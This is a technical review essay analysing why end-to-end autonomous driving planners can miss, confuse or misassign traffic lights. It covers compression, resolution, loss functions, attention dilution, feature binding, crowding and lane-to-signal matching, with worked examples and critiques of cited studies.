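Pooling replaces a block of cells with one cell. Suppose one cell in an 8 by 8 block responds to a red light with a value of 1 and the other 63 are 0. Average pooling gives $1/64 \approx 0.016$, which later layers can easily lose among small variations in the background. Max pooling keeps the largest value, 1, but it discards the light's position within the block and preserves a false detection just as well as a true one.

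Networks also use learned compression, which can preserve a small light if training rewards this. In *NTR*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a planner like DrivoR that compresses each camera image into 16 tokens and discards the rest of the image features. In the left-turn example, the colour of the red arrow would have to fit into those 16 tokens along with everything else in front of the car. Li and colleagues found that when the tokens are trained only on planning error, several attend to the same regions and end up with similar content.

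To address this, they added a training task in which they hid 30% of the image patches and trained the network to reconstruct the features of the hidden patches from the 16 tokens alone, favouring patches that showed vehicles, drivable road or traffic control. The planner's score rose from 7.71 to 8.00 on a Waymo benchmark based on human ratings. This is decent evidence that the tokens had lacked useful information, but the rating covers driving as a whole, so the missing information may not have been about lights.

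Overlap between tokens may also be harmless. *Towards Efficient and Effective Multi-Camera Encoding for End-to-End Driving* (2025) describes tokens that specialised without explicit supervision, some in lane markings, and calls their overlap in critical regions benign.

Other designs drop or merge image patches to save computation. In *ConDenseDrive* (2026), the network scores each patch by the attention it receives from a small set of tokens that training has adapted for planning. It keeps the patches with the highest scores and merges the others into one token,

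$$x_{\text{fuse}} = \sum_i s_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the content of patch $i$ and $s_i$ is its score. If the patch with the red arrow were among 500 merged patches with equal scores, it would supply one five-hundredth of the total weight. If its score were lower than the others, it would supply even less. The driving objective shapes the scores, so a network that has learned to rely on lights will probably keep them. The danger is for a network that hasn't, because the compression then removes evidence it was already neglecting.

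Published results on compression show little or no loss of accuracy on average. *Efficient Multi-Camera Tokenization with Triplanes for End-to-End Driving* (Ivanovic, Saltori and colleagues, 2025) reports using up to 72% fewer tokens with no loss of open-loop accuracy. *Prune2Drive* (2025) reports that discarding three quarters of the visual tokens lowered a vision-language model's accuracy score by only 0.01. A planner could match either result and still miss the occasional distant red light, because so few test cases would depend on one.

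*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that compression can help. Its experiments varied the number of bird's-eye-view tokens that a planner could attend to. With the full 100 by 100 grid, the planner successfully completed 36% of the Bench2Drive routes. Masking the far left and right of the grid and merging the remaining cells into 25 by 15 tokens raised the success rate to 57%, but reducing the tokens further to 20 by 12 lowered it to 41%. Holtz and colleagues suspect that the full grid let the planner memorise irrelevant landmarks.

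This is consistent with the pooling arithmetic, because the method places the features of neighbouring cells side by side and applies a learned projection, so it doesn't have to average a light with its empty neighbours. The compression also happens after the encoder has processed the images, so it can't restore a colour already lost by then.

### What happens at lower resolution

Weng and Yun tested the effect of image size on driving in the CARLA simulator. They fine-tuned the encoder of an existing single-camera planner for images at full size and at three quarters of the width and height. The smaller images led to significantly more red-light violations but hardly affected how often the car left its lane. One would expect this difference, since a lane marking runs through many cells and a light may not fill one.

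They then let the car use small images by default and switch to full size within 5 m of a traffic light. Red-light violations fell from 42 to 15 compared with using small images throughout, and from 43 to 17 in a second comparison with longer delays. The test was small, with 12 runs per configuration in the main evaluation. A light 5 m away already looks large, if the camera can see it at all, so pixel count may not fully explain the improvement. The planner's original training used full-size images, so it may have had better features at that size.

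Engineers have a good reason not to use full-size images everywhere, because the extra computation can delay the car's response. The computation in a convolutional network grows with image area, so doubling both width and height takes about four times as much. In Weng and Yun's simulations, the car still completed over 90% of its routes with an added delay of 100 milliseconds, but fewer than 10% with 200 milliseconds.

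Benchmark scores give engineers little incentive to use larger images. In *SimWAM* (2026), enlarging the images from 192 by 352 pixels to 384 by 672 raised the score on the first version of NAVSIM by 1.4 points, and doubling both sides again added only 0.3. That score has no term for traffic lights, so it can't show whether the largest images helped the planner read them. On the second version, which does score traffic-light compliance, *ForgeDrive* (2026) reports that doubling the image's width and height raised the score from 89.3 to 89.9, with the clearest gains in progress and comfort.

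Even perfect information about traffic lights may barely change a planner's overall score. When the planner in *DriveZero* received the state of each light directly as an input, its six benchmark scores rose by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. A planner that can't detect traffic lights might therefore lose no more than a point or two.

Some direct evidence that encoding destroys a light's colour comes from vision-language models that answer questions about traffic scenes but don't drive. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) describes a model that wrongly answered "Green" about a distant signal at night. The signal took up only a few image tokens, and its colour was unreliable after encoding. A planner with the same encoder could wrongly decide to go based on the same image. However, the low exposure had already removed much of the contrast, so the error came partly from the camera.

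*Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) found that most models' accuracy fell almost linearly with distance on several types of question, including one about colours in synthetic scenes. People answered the same colour questions accurately even at long range, so the information must still have been in those images, and the models either lost it or failed to use it.

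### Why training neglects small signals

Zhang and colleagues found at least one traffic element in 59% of nuScenes training samples and 65% of samples in a NAVSIM test set. But these elements occupy a tiny part of each sample, and most of the training error comes from everything else.

Suppose an auxiliary head has to mark the cells of a 100 by 100 bird's-eye grid that contain a traffic light, and the five lights of the left-turn example occupy one cell each. The usual training error is cross-entropy, $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer for a cell. If the network answers "no light" with 99% confidence everywhere, the 9,995 empty cells contribute about 100 to the total error and the five lights contribute about 23.

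If the network becomes 99.9% confident in each cell that there is no light, the error from the empty cells falls to about 10 and the error from the lights rises to about 35. The total drops from 123 to 45, although the network has become worse at detecting each light in the scene. Further training may eventually separate the lights from the background, but the early gains all come from predicting no light in every cell.

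Focal loss changes this by giving less weight to cells that the network already gets right:

$$\text{FL}(p_t) = -(1 - p_t)^{\gamma} \log p_t$$

With $\gamma = 0$, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, it multiplies the error from an empty cell at 99% confidence by $0.01^2 = 0.0001$, while a missed light at $p_t = 0.01$ keeps 98% of its error. In the example, the empty cells now contribute about 0.01 and the lights still contribute about 23. The total would now rise if the model became more confident that there are no lights.

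Zhang and colleagues use focal loss with two exponents, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$, on a heatmap that marks each traffic element as a small blurred spot. These settings match a common variant in which $\alpha$ has the same role as $\gamma$ in the original focal loss, and $\beta$ reduces the penalty for false detections close to the true centre.

Focal loss can't add pixels or examples, and it makes wrong labels more harmful. Zhang and colleagues note that driving datasets often lack labels for distant lights that have only just come into view. A network that correctly finds such a light is trained to treat it as background, and because the network was confident, focal loss gives this apparent error nearly full weight. To reduce this problem, they used an intermediate version of their detector to fill in missing labels.

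They also found that lights with an "unknown" state make up nearly half of the traffic-element labels in the front view, although such labels are useless for deciding whether to stop. They used fewer of these labels in training and more of the rare signs. They also avoided two standard ways of adding variety to training images: random colour changes, which can blur the distinction between red and green, and mirroring, which turns a left arrow into a right arrow.

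### Training planners on traffic elements

If planners neglect signals because training does little to make them encode this information, extra training on signals should improve their driving. Zhang and colleagues tested this with six planners on four benchmarks. They added an auxiliary head that predicts the location and type of each traffic element, with four light states and nine kinds of sign. Most of the planners also receive the head's output or internal features. DriveTransformer was already trained on traffic elements, so they gave it only information about how lanes connect.

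NAVSIM doesn't label the positions of lights and signs, so Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on another dataset, ran it on the NAVSIM images, and used estimated depth and laser measurements to place each detection in three dimensions. When they checked the detector by hand on 100 images with 1,126 traffic elements, it missed 96 elements and produced 92 false detections. Most of the errors involved small or distant objects, so the labels are least reliable for the signals that planners are most likely to miss.

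The table shows the overall scores on the second version of NAVSIM. The simulated data come from a separate project named SimScale.

| Planner | Original | With traffic elements | With simulated data | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 25.1 | 28.9 | 33.6 | 36.9 |
| DiffusionDrive | 29.4 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 |
| DrivoR | 48.3 | 51.8 | 54.6 | 57.9 |

In Zhang and colleagues' table, traffic elements add 3.3 to 3.8 points to the score on their own and 2.1 to 3.3 points on top of the simulated data. The average gain reaches 10 only when the simulated data are included, so the table doesn't support their statement that traffic elements improve the score by "roughly +10".

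The gains on the first version of NAVSIM were 1.1 to 1.7 points. On nuScenes, the average distance from the human path fell from 0.72 to 0.63 metres for VAD and from 0.34 to 0.29 metres for ORION. In closed loop on Bench2Drive, VAD's driving score rose from 42.3 to 56.4, but that version of VAD also received lane connections (a later section covers these), so it's unclear how much of the gain came from traffic elements.

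The tests of individual design choices are more informative about the cause. They all use LTF, a regression planner, on the second version of NAVSIM.

| Version of LTF | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 25.1 |
| Traffic elements as extra classes in the existing segmentation head, cross-entropy | 24.3 |
| Separate head, cross-entropy | 25.4 |
| Separate head, focal loss | 26.1 |
| Separate head, focal loss, max pooling, attention from planner to traffic elements | 27.5 |
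| The same, with traffic elements joined directly to the bird's-eye-view features instead of attention | 28.9 |

The segmentation head labels each cell of the bird's-eye grid, for example as road or vehicle. Adding 13 types of traffic element to the original seven classes made the planner slightly worse than having no such training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the dense background, which dominates the error as in the grid example. They credit the separate head with a gain of 1.8 points, from 24.3 to 26.1, but that gain appears to include the change to focal loss. The separate head alone seems to add 1.1 points and focal loss another 0.7.

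The effect of max pooling is harder to isolate. The increase from 26.1 to 27.5 seems to combine the effects of max pooling and attention. Attention added 0.6 in a different comparison, which would leave about 0.8 for max pooling if the effects simply add up. Each version has a single score with no spread across training runs, so differences this small could be partly chance. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one increase because it fits the explanation that small targets get lost unless the design preserves them.

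The higher scores don't come mainly from better obedience at red lights. In NAVSIM's second stage, LTF's traffic-light compliance rose from 98.0% to 98.9%, while DiffusionDrive's fell from 98.2% to 98.1%. LTF's score for avoiding collisions rose more, from 77.7% to 80.9%. Training on lights without signs gave LTF an overall score of only 26.7, so signs seem to account for more than half of the gain. This makes sense if a "straight ahead" sign helps the planner work out where its lane goes.

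Some of the gain may come from having any extra task that teaches the network about the scene's layout, even one that doesn't involve signals. When Zhang and colleagues trained LTF to estimate the depth of the whole image, with no traffic elements, it scored 27.7, better than when it was trained on lights alone. Still, the type of each traffic element seems to matter, since a control version that learned only the elements' locations scored 26.2.

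The study supports the view that these research planners under-represent traffic lights and signs as a group. It is weaker evidence about distant lights, because the added training covers only the area up to 30 or 32 metres ahead. A car braking gently from 50 km/h needs slightly more distance than that to stop, and a light on the far side of a junction is further away than the stop line.

It also doesn't show that commercial systems have the same weakness. None of the six planners is a commercial product, and a carmaker can use larger images and train on far more red lights. In an image 3,840 pixels wide with the same 70-degree view, for instance, the lens at 100 m would span about 8 pixels instead of 3.4, if the software didn't shrink the image first.

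## How many objects interfere with one another

Even if the encoder preserves the red arrow well, a later stage may confuse it with the objects around it, so a sharper image would not prevent every error in a cluttered scene. Attention may spread its weight over too many objects, the network may combine one object's colour with another's shape, or a detector may merge two neighbours or drop one of them. Most of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from systems that don't drive.

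### Diluted attention

Because attention gives even irrelevant tokens some weight, many weak distractors can together outweigh the relevant signal. Suppose the relevant signal scores $m$ higher than each of $n$ distractors, which all have the same score. The attention formula then gives the relevant signal a weight of

$$\alpha = \frac{e^m}{e^m + n}$$

| Distractors | Weight if $m = 4$ | Weight if $m = 5.69$ | Weight if $m = 12$ |
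|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.94 |

The value 5.69 comes from Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*. They fed about 4,000 tokens of computer code to Gemma 2B, a small language model, and recorded the scores in each of its attention heads (the attention operations that a network runs side by side). The gap between the highest and lowest score, which limits how far one token can lead the others, averaged 5.69 and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78.

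Veličković and colleagues also prove that if the gap between the highest and lowest score never exceeds a fixed $\delta$, dilution is unavoidable as the number of items $n$ grows. No item can have a weight above $e^{\delta}/n$, which approaches zero.

In a test of this effect, a small network with one attention head was trained on sets of at most 16 items to find the largest item and report one of its features. Accuracy was 98.6% with 16 items, 97.1% with 32, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. Dilution may not explain all of this decline, because larger sets also tend to contain more items nearly as large as the largest.

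The small drop from 16 to 32 items is probably the most relevant to driving, because a busy junction may have twice as many lights as the junctions in the training data, but it won't have a thousand times as many.

A more basic reason the proof doesn't transfer directly to planners is that clutter doesn't add tokens. A 100 by 100 bird's-eye grid has 10,000 cells whether the road is empty or full, so the network has had to cope with 10,000 tokens throughout its training. Clutter changes what those tokens contain, so that more of them resemble the relevant signal.

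If the red arrow scores 12 and the 10,000 other cells each score 0, the arrow gets 94% of the weight. If four of those cells contain other traffic lights and each score 11, the arrow's share falls to 39%. In this made-up example, four similar objects take far more weight from the arrow than 10,000 dissimilar ones.

A weight of 39% doesn't have to cause an error. If the arrow's information sits in numbers that the other lights leave at zero, later layers can scale it back up. An error is more likely when the arrow and the other lights use the same numbers, because the average then mixes their information.

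### Attempts to sharpen attention

One remedy is to divide all the scores by a number below 1, known as the temperature, before turning them into weights. With a temperature of 0.5, the top-scoring object's lead of 4 becomes 8, and its weight among 100 distractors rises from 0.35 to 0.97. Veličković and colleagues tried lowering the temperature when the weights were too evenly spread. When the task was to find the largest item, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 57.7% with 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% with 16,384.

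The gains are small partly because sharpening can't correct a wrong ranking. If the straight-ahead green light scores higher than the red arrow, a lower temperature gives the green light even more weight. This is why Veličković and colleagues warn that a temperature of zero, which puts all the weight on the top item, would make a trained network less accurate. The method worked better when they also used it during training, with Gemma 2B improving on nearly all of 30 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting.

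*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) uses a related method outside driving. It lowers the attention temperature when items are very similar, because ordinary attention would give them almost equal weights. This seems well suited to a row of near-identical traffic lights, but it has the same weakness, since it gives even more weight to the wrong light if that light scores highest.

The proof applies to each head separately, so it still holds when a model has more heads. Adding more heads could still help in practice if one of them learns to be very selective. The largest gap in Gemma 2B, 14.78, would give one item more than 99% of the weight among 10,000 equal distractors.

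Researchers disagree about whether other forms of attention would solve the problem. Veličković and colleagues suggest linear attention, among other options, because its weights don't have to add up to one. *SEMA* (2025) cites evidence that linear attention spreads its weight much faster than ordinary attention. The two papers may be referring to different versions of linear attention, since only some require the weights to add up to one. *SEMA* also concludes that differential attention, which subtracts one set of weights from another to cancel noise, becomes diluted too.

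### Features joined to the wrong object

Suppose a network describes each light with four numbers, for red, green, arrow and round. A red arrow is $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and a round green light is $(0, 1, 0, 1)$. Their sum is $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. A green arrow and a round red light also add up to $(1, 1, 1, 1)$. A car turning left has to wait in the first scene and may go in the second, but a planner that receives only the sum can't distinguish the two scenes.

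Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A network could avoid it by using a separate number for every combination, such as "red arrow". Three colours and four shapes would then take 12 numbers instead of 7, and the network would have to learn each combination separately. With one number for each colour and each shape, anything it learns about red also applies to red arrows, even if it has rarely seen them.

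Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested whether vision-language models have this problem. They asked GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to find a target among 4 to 50 distractors. When the target was a green circle among red circles, every model had perfect accuracy regardless of the number of distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added.

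The number of objects can't explain this difference, because it varied over the same range in both tasks. The difference arose because the distractors in the second task together had all the target's features. This fits the made-up attention example, in which similar objects caused most of the interference.

Campbell and colleagues then asked the models to describe scenes of 8 to 15 objects and counted the groups of three in each scene that could lead to a false combination. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form such a group because a model that mixes up their features may report a yellow X. The models made more errors on scenes that contained more of these groups.

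In the left-turn example, if the side-street light is round, the red arrow, the round red light and any one of the round green lights form such a group. The false combination would be a green arrow, an error that would send the car into the junction.

In another task, GPT-4v identified all the features of several pairs of objects in 85% of cases when the pairs were in one image, and in 100% when each pair had its own image. This is better evidence of interference than the correlations, since the objects were the same in both conditions. However, separate images may also have given the model more image tokens for each object, which could have improved its accuracy.

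### Tests on newer models

All of those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones seem to do better. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Every model scored near the maximum when one feature was enough to identify the target. When the target was defined by a combination of features, accuracy fell steeply as the number of objects grew for GPT-4o and o4-mini, but only gently for Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it could reason before answering.

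*I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) had also found that GPT-4o tended to perform worse as the number of distractors increased. The correlations were modest, at -0.27 and -0.24 in two versions of the task.

Reasoning time may matter. *Do vision-language models search like humans?* notes that people are about 98% accurate at these searches because they take longer when there are more objects. A car approaching a junction has much less freedom to take extra time.

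In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) showed single letters in different colours to a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and compared its internal features for each combination of letter and colour. A red L and a red T had partly similar features, as one would expect if the model reuses the same numbers for a colour or shape across combinations. The observed pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared numbers, and 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate numbers for each combination.

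When the model searched for a target, it attended mainly to distractors that shared the target's colour or shape. Haputhanthri and colleagues treat this as the cause of the errors, but the attention pattern alone doesn't establish that. Attending to these objects could also be a sensible way to search, since they are the ones worth checking.

Their training experiment is more persuasive. They used 2,000 scenes of 50 objects to train one version of the model to answer straight away and another to first list objects one at a time with their position, shape and colour. Both versions were almost perfect at finding a single target. Only the version that listed objects stayed accurate when the test scenes contained more targets, although extra targets should make the search easier. Listing objects also reduced the model's attention to distractors.

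A driving system could check each light in turn, but that takes time, and even a short delay harmed driving performance in Weng and Yun's simulations. It could instead make one token per light, as Zou and colleagues do, which keeps each light's colour and shape together. But the problem returns when attention averages the tokens, unless nearly all the weight goes to one token.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models use an object's position as a kind of label to join its features, and traced binding errors to failures of this labelling. This suggests a particular risk for traffic lights, which often hang close together, though the study did not test traffic lights or planners.

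### Crowding

People find it harder to recognise a letter when other letters are close to it, even if they could easily read it alone. This effect is called crowding, and the nearby objects are called flankers. Volokitin (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, found a similar effect in image-recognition networks trained on isolated objects. Their accuracy fell as flankers were added or moved closer to the target. The effect also depended on how similar the flankers were to the target, and it was stronger in networks that pooled features in early layers.

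Adding flankers to the training images did not help. If the same were true of planners, more recordings of busy junctions would not solve the problem. But these networks are old and much smaller than current ones, so the result is weak evidence of what more data would do for a modern driving system.

*Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks* (2019) confirmed that flankers reduced accuracy in every network it tested, usually more when they were closer to the target. It also found that flankers had unpredictable effects when the networks had not learned to recognise them. An unfamiliar advertisement next to a traffic light might therefore bias one network towards "red" and another towards "green".

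With the camera from the earlier example, a red arrow hanging 1 m from the nearest green light appears about 11 pixels from it at a distance of 100 m. That is less than one 16-pixel cell, so both may fall into the same cell of the feature map. At 50 m they are 23 pixels apart, and at 20 m they are 57 pixels apart, or more than three cells. Like small size, crowding therefore explains errors made while approaching a light better than it explains setting off after a full stop.

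### Merged and dropped detections

Many detectors propose several boxes for the same object and then remove the duplicates. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest confidence and deletes any other box that overlaps it too much. Engineers measure the overlap as the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. For two boxes of the same size at the same height, with width $w$ and a distance $d$ between their centres, this is

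$$\text{overlap} = \frac{w - d}{w + d}$$

for $d$ smaller than $w$. If the limit is 0.5, the detector deletes the second box whenever $d$ is less than a third of $w$. Two pedestrians with boxes 0.6 m wide would become one if their centres appeared less than 0.2 m apart from the car's point of view. This can easily happen in a group at a crossing, where one person stands partly behind another. Raising the limit to 0.7 would shrink that distance to about 0.11 m, at the cost of more duplicates.

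This kind of error is less likely with traffic lights. Accurate boxes around two lights that hang side by side don't overlap. A light at the next junction may appear right behind a nearer one, but if it is twice as far away, its box has a quarter of the area. The overlap then can't exceed 0.25, so the detector would normally keep both.

Other detectors use object queries, a fixed set of learned vectors that each output one object or "no object". Zhang and colleagues built one version of their traffic-element head this way. Each query gives a position in the image and a score for each type of element. During training, the usual method pairs each real object with one query and teaches the remaining queries to output "no object".

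The number of queries limits how many objects the detector can report. A detector with 20 queries will miss at least three of 23 pedestrians. Engineers can avoid this by using far more queries than they expect to need.

Objects that are close together can cause errors even when there are spare queries. Suppose two pedestrians stand 2 m and 3 m to the right of the car's path, and one query gives them equal weight. It may report a single person at 2.5 m, where nobody is standing. A second query could still detect the missing person, but training discourages two queries from reporting the same object. If the network's features for the two people are nearly the same, the second query may wrongly output "no object".

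Merging can also happen on a bird's-eye grid. The traffic-element heatmap that Zhang and colleagues use on NAVSIM has no height dimension, so two lights on the same pole appear in almost the same place. Their labels distinguish red from green, so the grid can represent one light of each colour. But the labels for lights give only the state, not the shape. If one of the lights is an arrow, the planner can't determine from the labels whether it is the red one or the green one, and would have to get that from its other image features.

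These results don't show how often crowds make a driving system miss someone. Zhang and colleagues report collisions and path errors, but not the share of pedestrians missed in crowded scenes. Their hand-checked sample of traffic elements doesn't separate crowded lights from isolated ones either. A miss rate for a stand-alone pedestrian detector would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't give the rate for an end-to-end planner, which may not rely on the detections.

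Clutter can also make a system detect objects that aren't there. Li and colleagues use automatically generated masks to mark important parts of their training images. Some masks wrongly mark people in advertisements as pedestrians, or conspicuous roadside objects as traffic signals. The masks only guide training, so these errors don't mean that the finished planner makes the same mistakes.

### Evidence from end-to-end planners

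The closest evidence of interference in an end-to-end planner comes from an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on nuScenes. They gave the planner, VAD, a graph of the scene whose nodes are lanes and traffic elements. The links show which lanes connect and which elements govern each lane, and a small network passed information along them. The planner then received the features of the car's own lane in one version and a summary of the whole graph in the other.

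| Version of VAD | Average path error | Collisions within 1 s | Within 2 s | Within 3 s | Average collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 0.72 m | 0.07% | 0.17% | 0.41% | 0.22% |
| Own lane | 0.62 m | 0.07% | 0.18% | 0.43% | 0.23% |
| Whole graph | 0.64 m | 0.33% | 0.50% | 0.68% | 0.50% |

Using the whole graph more than doubled the average collision rate but barely changed the path error. Zhang and colleagues conclude that irrelevant lanes and signals interfered with the planner's attention.

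However, the two versions also summarise the graph differently. The own-lane version uses the features of a single node, while the whole-graph version averages the features of all the nodes equally. In a graph with 40 nodes, the car's own lane would make up one fortieth of that average. The planner's attention could not change this weighting, because the averaging happens before the planner receives the summary.

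Averaging also obscures which lane the car is in. Each lane node has a marker that is 1 for the lane nearest the car and 0 for the others. Averaged over 40 nodes, the marker is always 1/40, whichever lane is nearest. Unless the graph network has already combined the marker with that lane's signals, the planner can't determine which red light applies. This is the binding problem again, and averaging would cause it even without distraction. A fairer test would summarize both versions the same way, for instance by averaging only over the nodes connected to the car's lane.

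The collision counts are also small. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples. If the collision rate is a share of those samples, the rates within one second correspond to about 4 collisions and about 20. Many samples come from the same drives, so a few difficult scenes could account for much of the difference.

The own-lane graph did not reduce collisions compared with no graph. When Zhang and colleagues gave the planner the same own-lane information as a short text, the average collision rate was 0.16%. How the information is encoded therefore affects the collision rate, which is another reason not to attribute the whole difference between 0.23% and 0.50% to distraction.

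In the same study, a simple rule added to VAD that made the car stop for any red light within 30 m raised the collision rate within three seconds from 0.41% to 0.76%. A rule that applied only to red lights for the car's own lane lowered it to 0.35%. So irrelevant red lights are common enough in nuScenes to cause trouble for a system that obeys all of them, but this doesn't show that VAD itself mistakes them for relevant ones. Some of the extra collisions may be artefacts of open-loop testing, in which a recorded car behind can't brake for a car that stops unexpectedly.

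In a third test, Zhang and colleagues inserted false traffic elements into the information that LTF's planner receives. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM fell gradually as they made the disturbance stronger, but stayed above the original LTF's. This is some evidence that a planner can tolerate a moderate number of false signals. But the false elements entered after the network had processed the images, so the test does not measure interference at earlier stages.

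Probably no published study has added distractors to a scene in steps and counted an end-to-end planner's errors. *Distracted Robot* (2025) ran a close equivalent in robotics, placing 1 to 12 extra objects around the item that a simulated robot had to handle.

In closed-loop driving, *Fail2Drive* (2026) found that some planners react badly to harmless objects. The planner PlanT 2.0 swerved widely to avoid a single mailbox on the centreline, even though it was out of the car's way. *Fail2Drive* attributes this to the mailbox's position, which resembled that of the traffic cones in a simulated construction site. Because a single object triggered the error, it looks more like a mistaken association than interference between many objects. PlanT 2.0 also appears to plan from a list of objects instead of camera images. If so, image features can't have caused the error.

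Some evidence suggests that clutter is not a major cause of planning errors. Li and colleagues looked at cases in which their planner's path still differed from the human one after their extra training. The failures involved unclear road layouts, difficult weather and uncertainty about where the driver meant to go, with no consistent pattern of missed small road users or traffic controls. But comparing paths would not reveal every missed pedestrian, because a planner can match the human path in a crowded scene without detecting everyone in it, as long as nobody steps into the road.

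## How a light is matched to the wrong lane

A planner may have the right colour and shape for every light in view and still run a red light, because it applies the wrong light to its own lane. Signal assignment is the step that should prevent this. OpenLane-V2, a public dataset of road scenes, represents the correct assignment as a table with one row per lane and one column per traffic element. An entry is 1 if the light or sign governs the lane and 0 if it doesn't. For the lights in the left-turn example, the table would be:

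| Lane | Red arrow | First straight-ahead green | Second straight-ahead green | Next junction's green | Side street's red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car's left-turn lane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight-ahead lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Side-street lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next junction's light has only zeros because I have assumed that its lanes are too far away to have rows.

According to *Coherent Online Road Topology Estimation and Reasoning with Standard-Definition Maps* (2025), the lane labels extend 50 m ahead of and behind the car and 25 m to either side.

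To use the table, the car finds its own row and checks the colour of each light marked 1. Let $R_{ij}$ be the entry for lane $i$ and light $j$, and let $r_j$ be 1 if light $j$ is red and 0 otherwise. A simple rule is then to stop if

$$\sum_j R_{ij}\, r_j > 0$$

In the example, the car's row is $(1,0,0,0,0)$ and the red lights are $(1,0,0,0,1)$, so the sum is 1 and the car waits. If the network puts the 1 in the second column instead of the first, the sum is 0 and the car turns left on a green light meant for straight-ahead traffic. Leaving the 1 out has the same result, because the row then looks like that of a lane with no light. An extra 1 in the last column does no harm while the arrow is red, but it causes a false stop if the arrow turns green before the side street's light does.

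A car that uses the wrong row of the table can follow the wrong light even if the table is correct. Zhang and colleagues use the row for the lane centreline closest to the car, so if lanes are 3.5 m wide, a sideways position error of more than 1.75 m selects the neighbouring lane. A lane where drivers can either turn left or go straight on needs a separate row for each path. The dataset allows this because its centrelines can run through junctions, but the car then has to know which path it will take.

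OpenLane-V2 has two subsets of 1,000 scenes each, labelled at two frames per second. According to *TopoMLP* (2023), subset A comes from the Argoverse 2 dataset, with seven camera views, and subset B from nuScenes, with six. Researchers compare methods by an overall score, which *TopoCurve* (2026) gives as

$$\text{OLS} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[\text{DET}_l + \text{DET}_t + \sqrt{\text{TOP}_{ll}} + \sqrt{\text{TOP}_{lt}}\right]$$

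The two DET terms measure how well a method detects lanes and traffic elements. $\text{TOP}_{ll}$ measures how well it connects lanes to each other, and $\text{TOP}_{lt}$ measures how well it matches traffic elements to lanes. Because of the square root, a matching score of 0.25 counts as 0.5. The matching score makes up only a quarter of the total and covers all the labelled lanes, not just the one the car is in. A method could therefore score well overall and still be poor at finding the light that applies to the car's lane.

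### More lights, more chances of a wrong match

If a system has an independent 1% chance of matching each light to the wrong lane, the chance of at least one wrong match among $n$ lights is $1 - 0.99^n$, or 7.7% for eight lights. Eight is close to the average of 7.02 labelled lights per image that *Fool the Stoplight* (Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues, 2025) reports for the DriveU dataset. The averages are lower in LISA (2.96) and Bosch's dataset (1.85).

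Many of these wrong matches would not affect the car. Suppose there are four lanes, one of the eight lights governs the car's lane, and a wrongly matched light is equally likely to be assigned to any of the three wrong lanes. The car's own row is then wrong in about 3.3% of scenes, which is less than half of 7.7% but more than three times the 1% for a single light.

Real errors cluster in the same images. The model from Zou and colleagues gets the colour right for 90.2% of movements. If its errors were independent, it would get all four movements in an image right about 66% of the time ($0.902^4$). It actually gets all four colours and all four stop-or-go labels right in 80.3% of images, which means the images with errors average about two wrong colours. One likely reason is that a left turn and a U-turn often share a light, so a single mistake affects both.

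### Stored maps

The most direct way to match lights to lanes is to have people do it in advance, using a detailed map that can store each light's position and the lane it governs. Apollo, an open-source driving platform, uses the car's estimated position to calculate where each stored light should appear in the camera image. One network then searches that region for the light, and another classifies its colour.

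Projecting a light's expected position into the image requires accurate alignment. With the 1,600-pixel camera from the earlier example, an error of one degree in the car's heading shifts every expected position by about 20 pixels. At 100 m, two lights 1 m apart are only about 11 pixels apart in the image, so the red arrow's expected position could be closest to a light two places away. *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) calls the projection unreliable for this reason and notes that it requires large search regions. With a larger region, the system is less likely to miss the arrow, but the region is more likely to include a green light as well.

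Maps also go out of date. If a city replaces a round light with an arrow, the stored assignment may stay wrong until somebody corrects it, and every car with that map may repeat the error at that junction. A map error is therefore one possible explanation for the incidents at Joppa. The method also works only on streets that somebody has annotated. Polley and colleagues add that the heights of lights, which the projection needs, are particularly scarce in map data.

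A major advantage of a map is that it shows where a light should be. Pavlitska and colleagues make this point about deliberate attacks that hide a light from the detector, but it also applies to ordinary misses. A car that fails to detect its red arrow may treat its lane as having no signal, whereas a car with a map can treat the colour as unknown and slow down.

Some systems without a map follow the largest and topmost light. Polley and colleagues found no evaluation of this rule and expect it to work badly, because that light often controls another lane. In the left-turn example, the arrow and the two green lights beside it might be the same size and at the same height, so an error of a pixel or two could determine which light the car follows.

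### Arrow shapes and road markings

Polley and colleagues try to replace the map with the arrows painted on the road. Their system detects the arrows, decides which belong to the car's lane, and matches those to traffic lights with the same arrow, so a car in a lane marked with a left arrow should follow the light with a left arrow. Their reasoning is that road arrows are larger than traffic lights and that the relevant one usually appears near the centre of the image.

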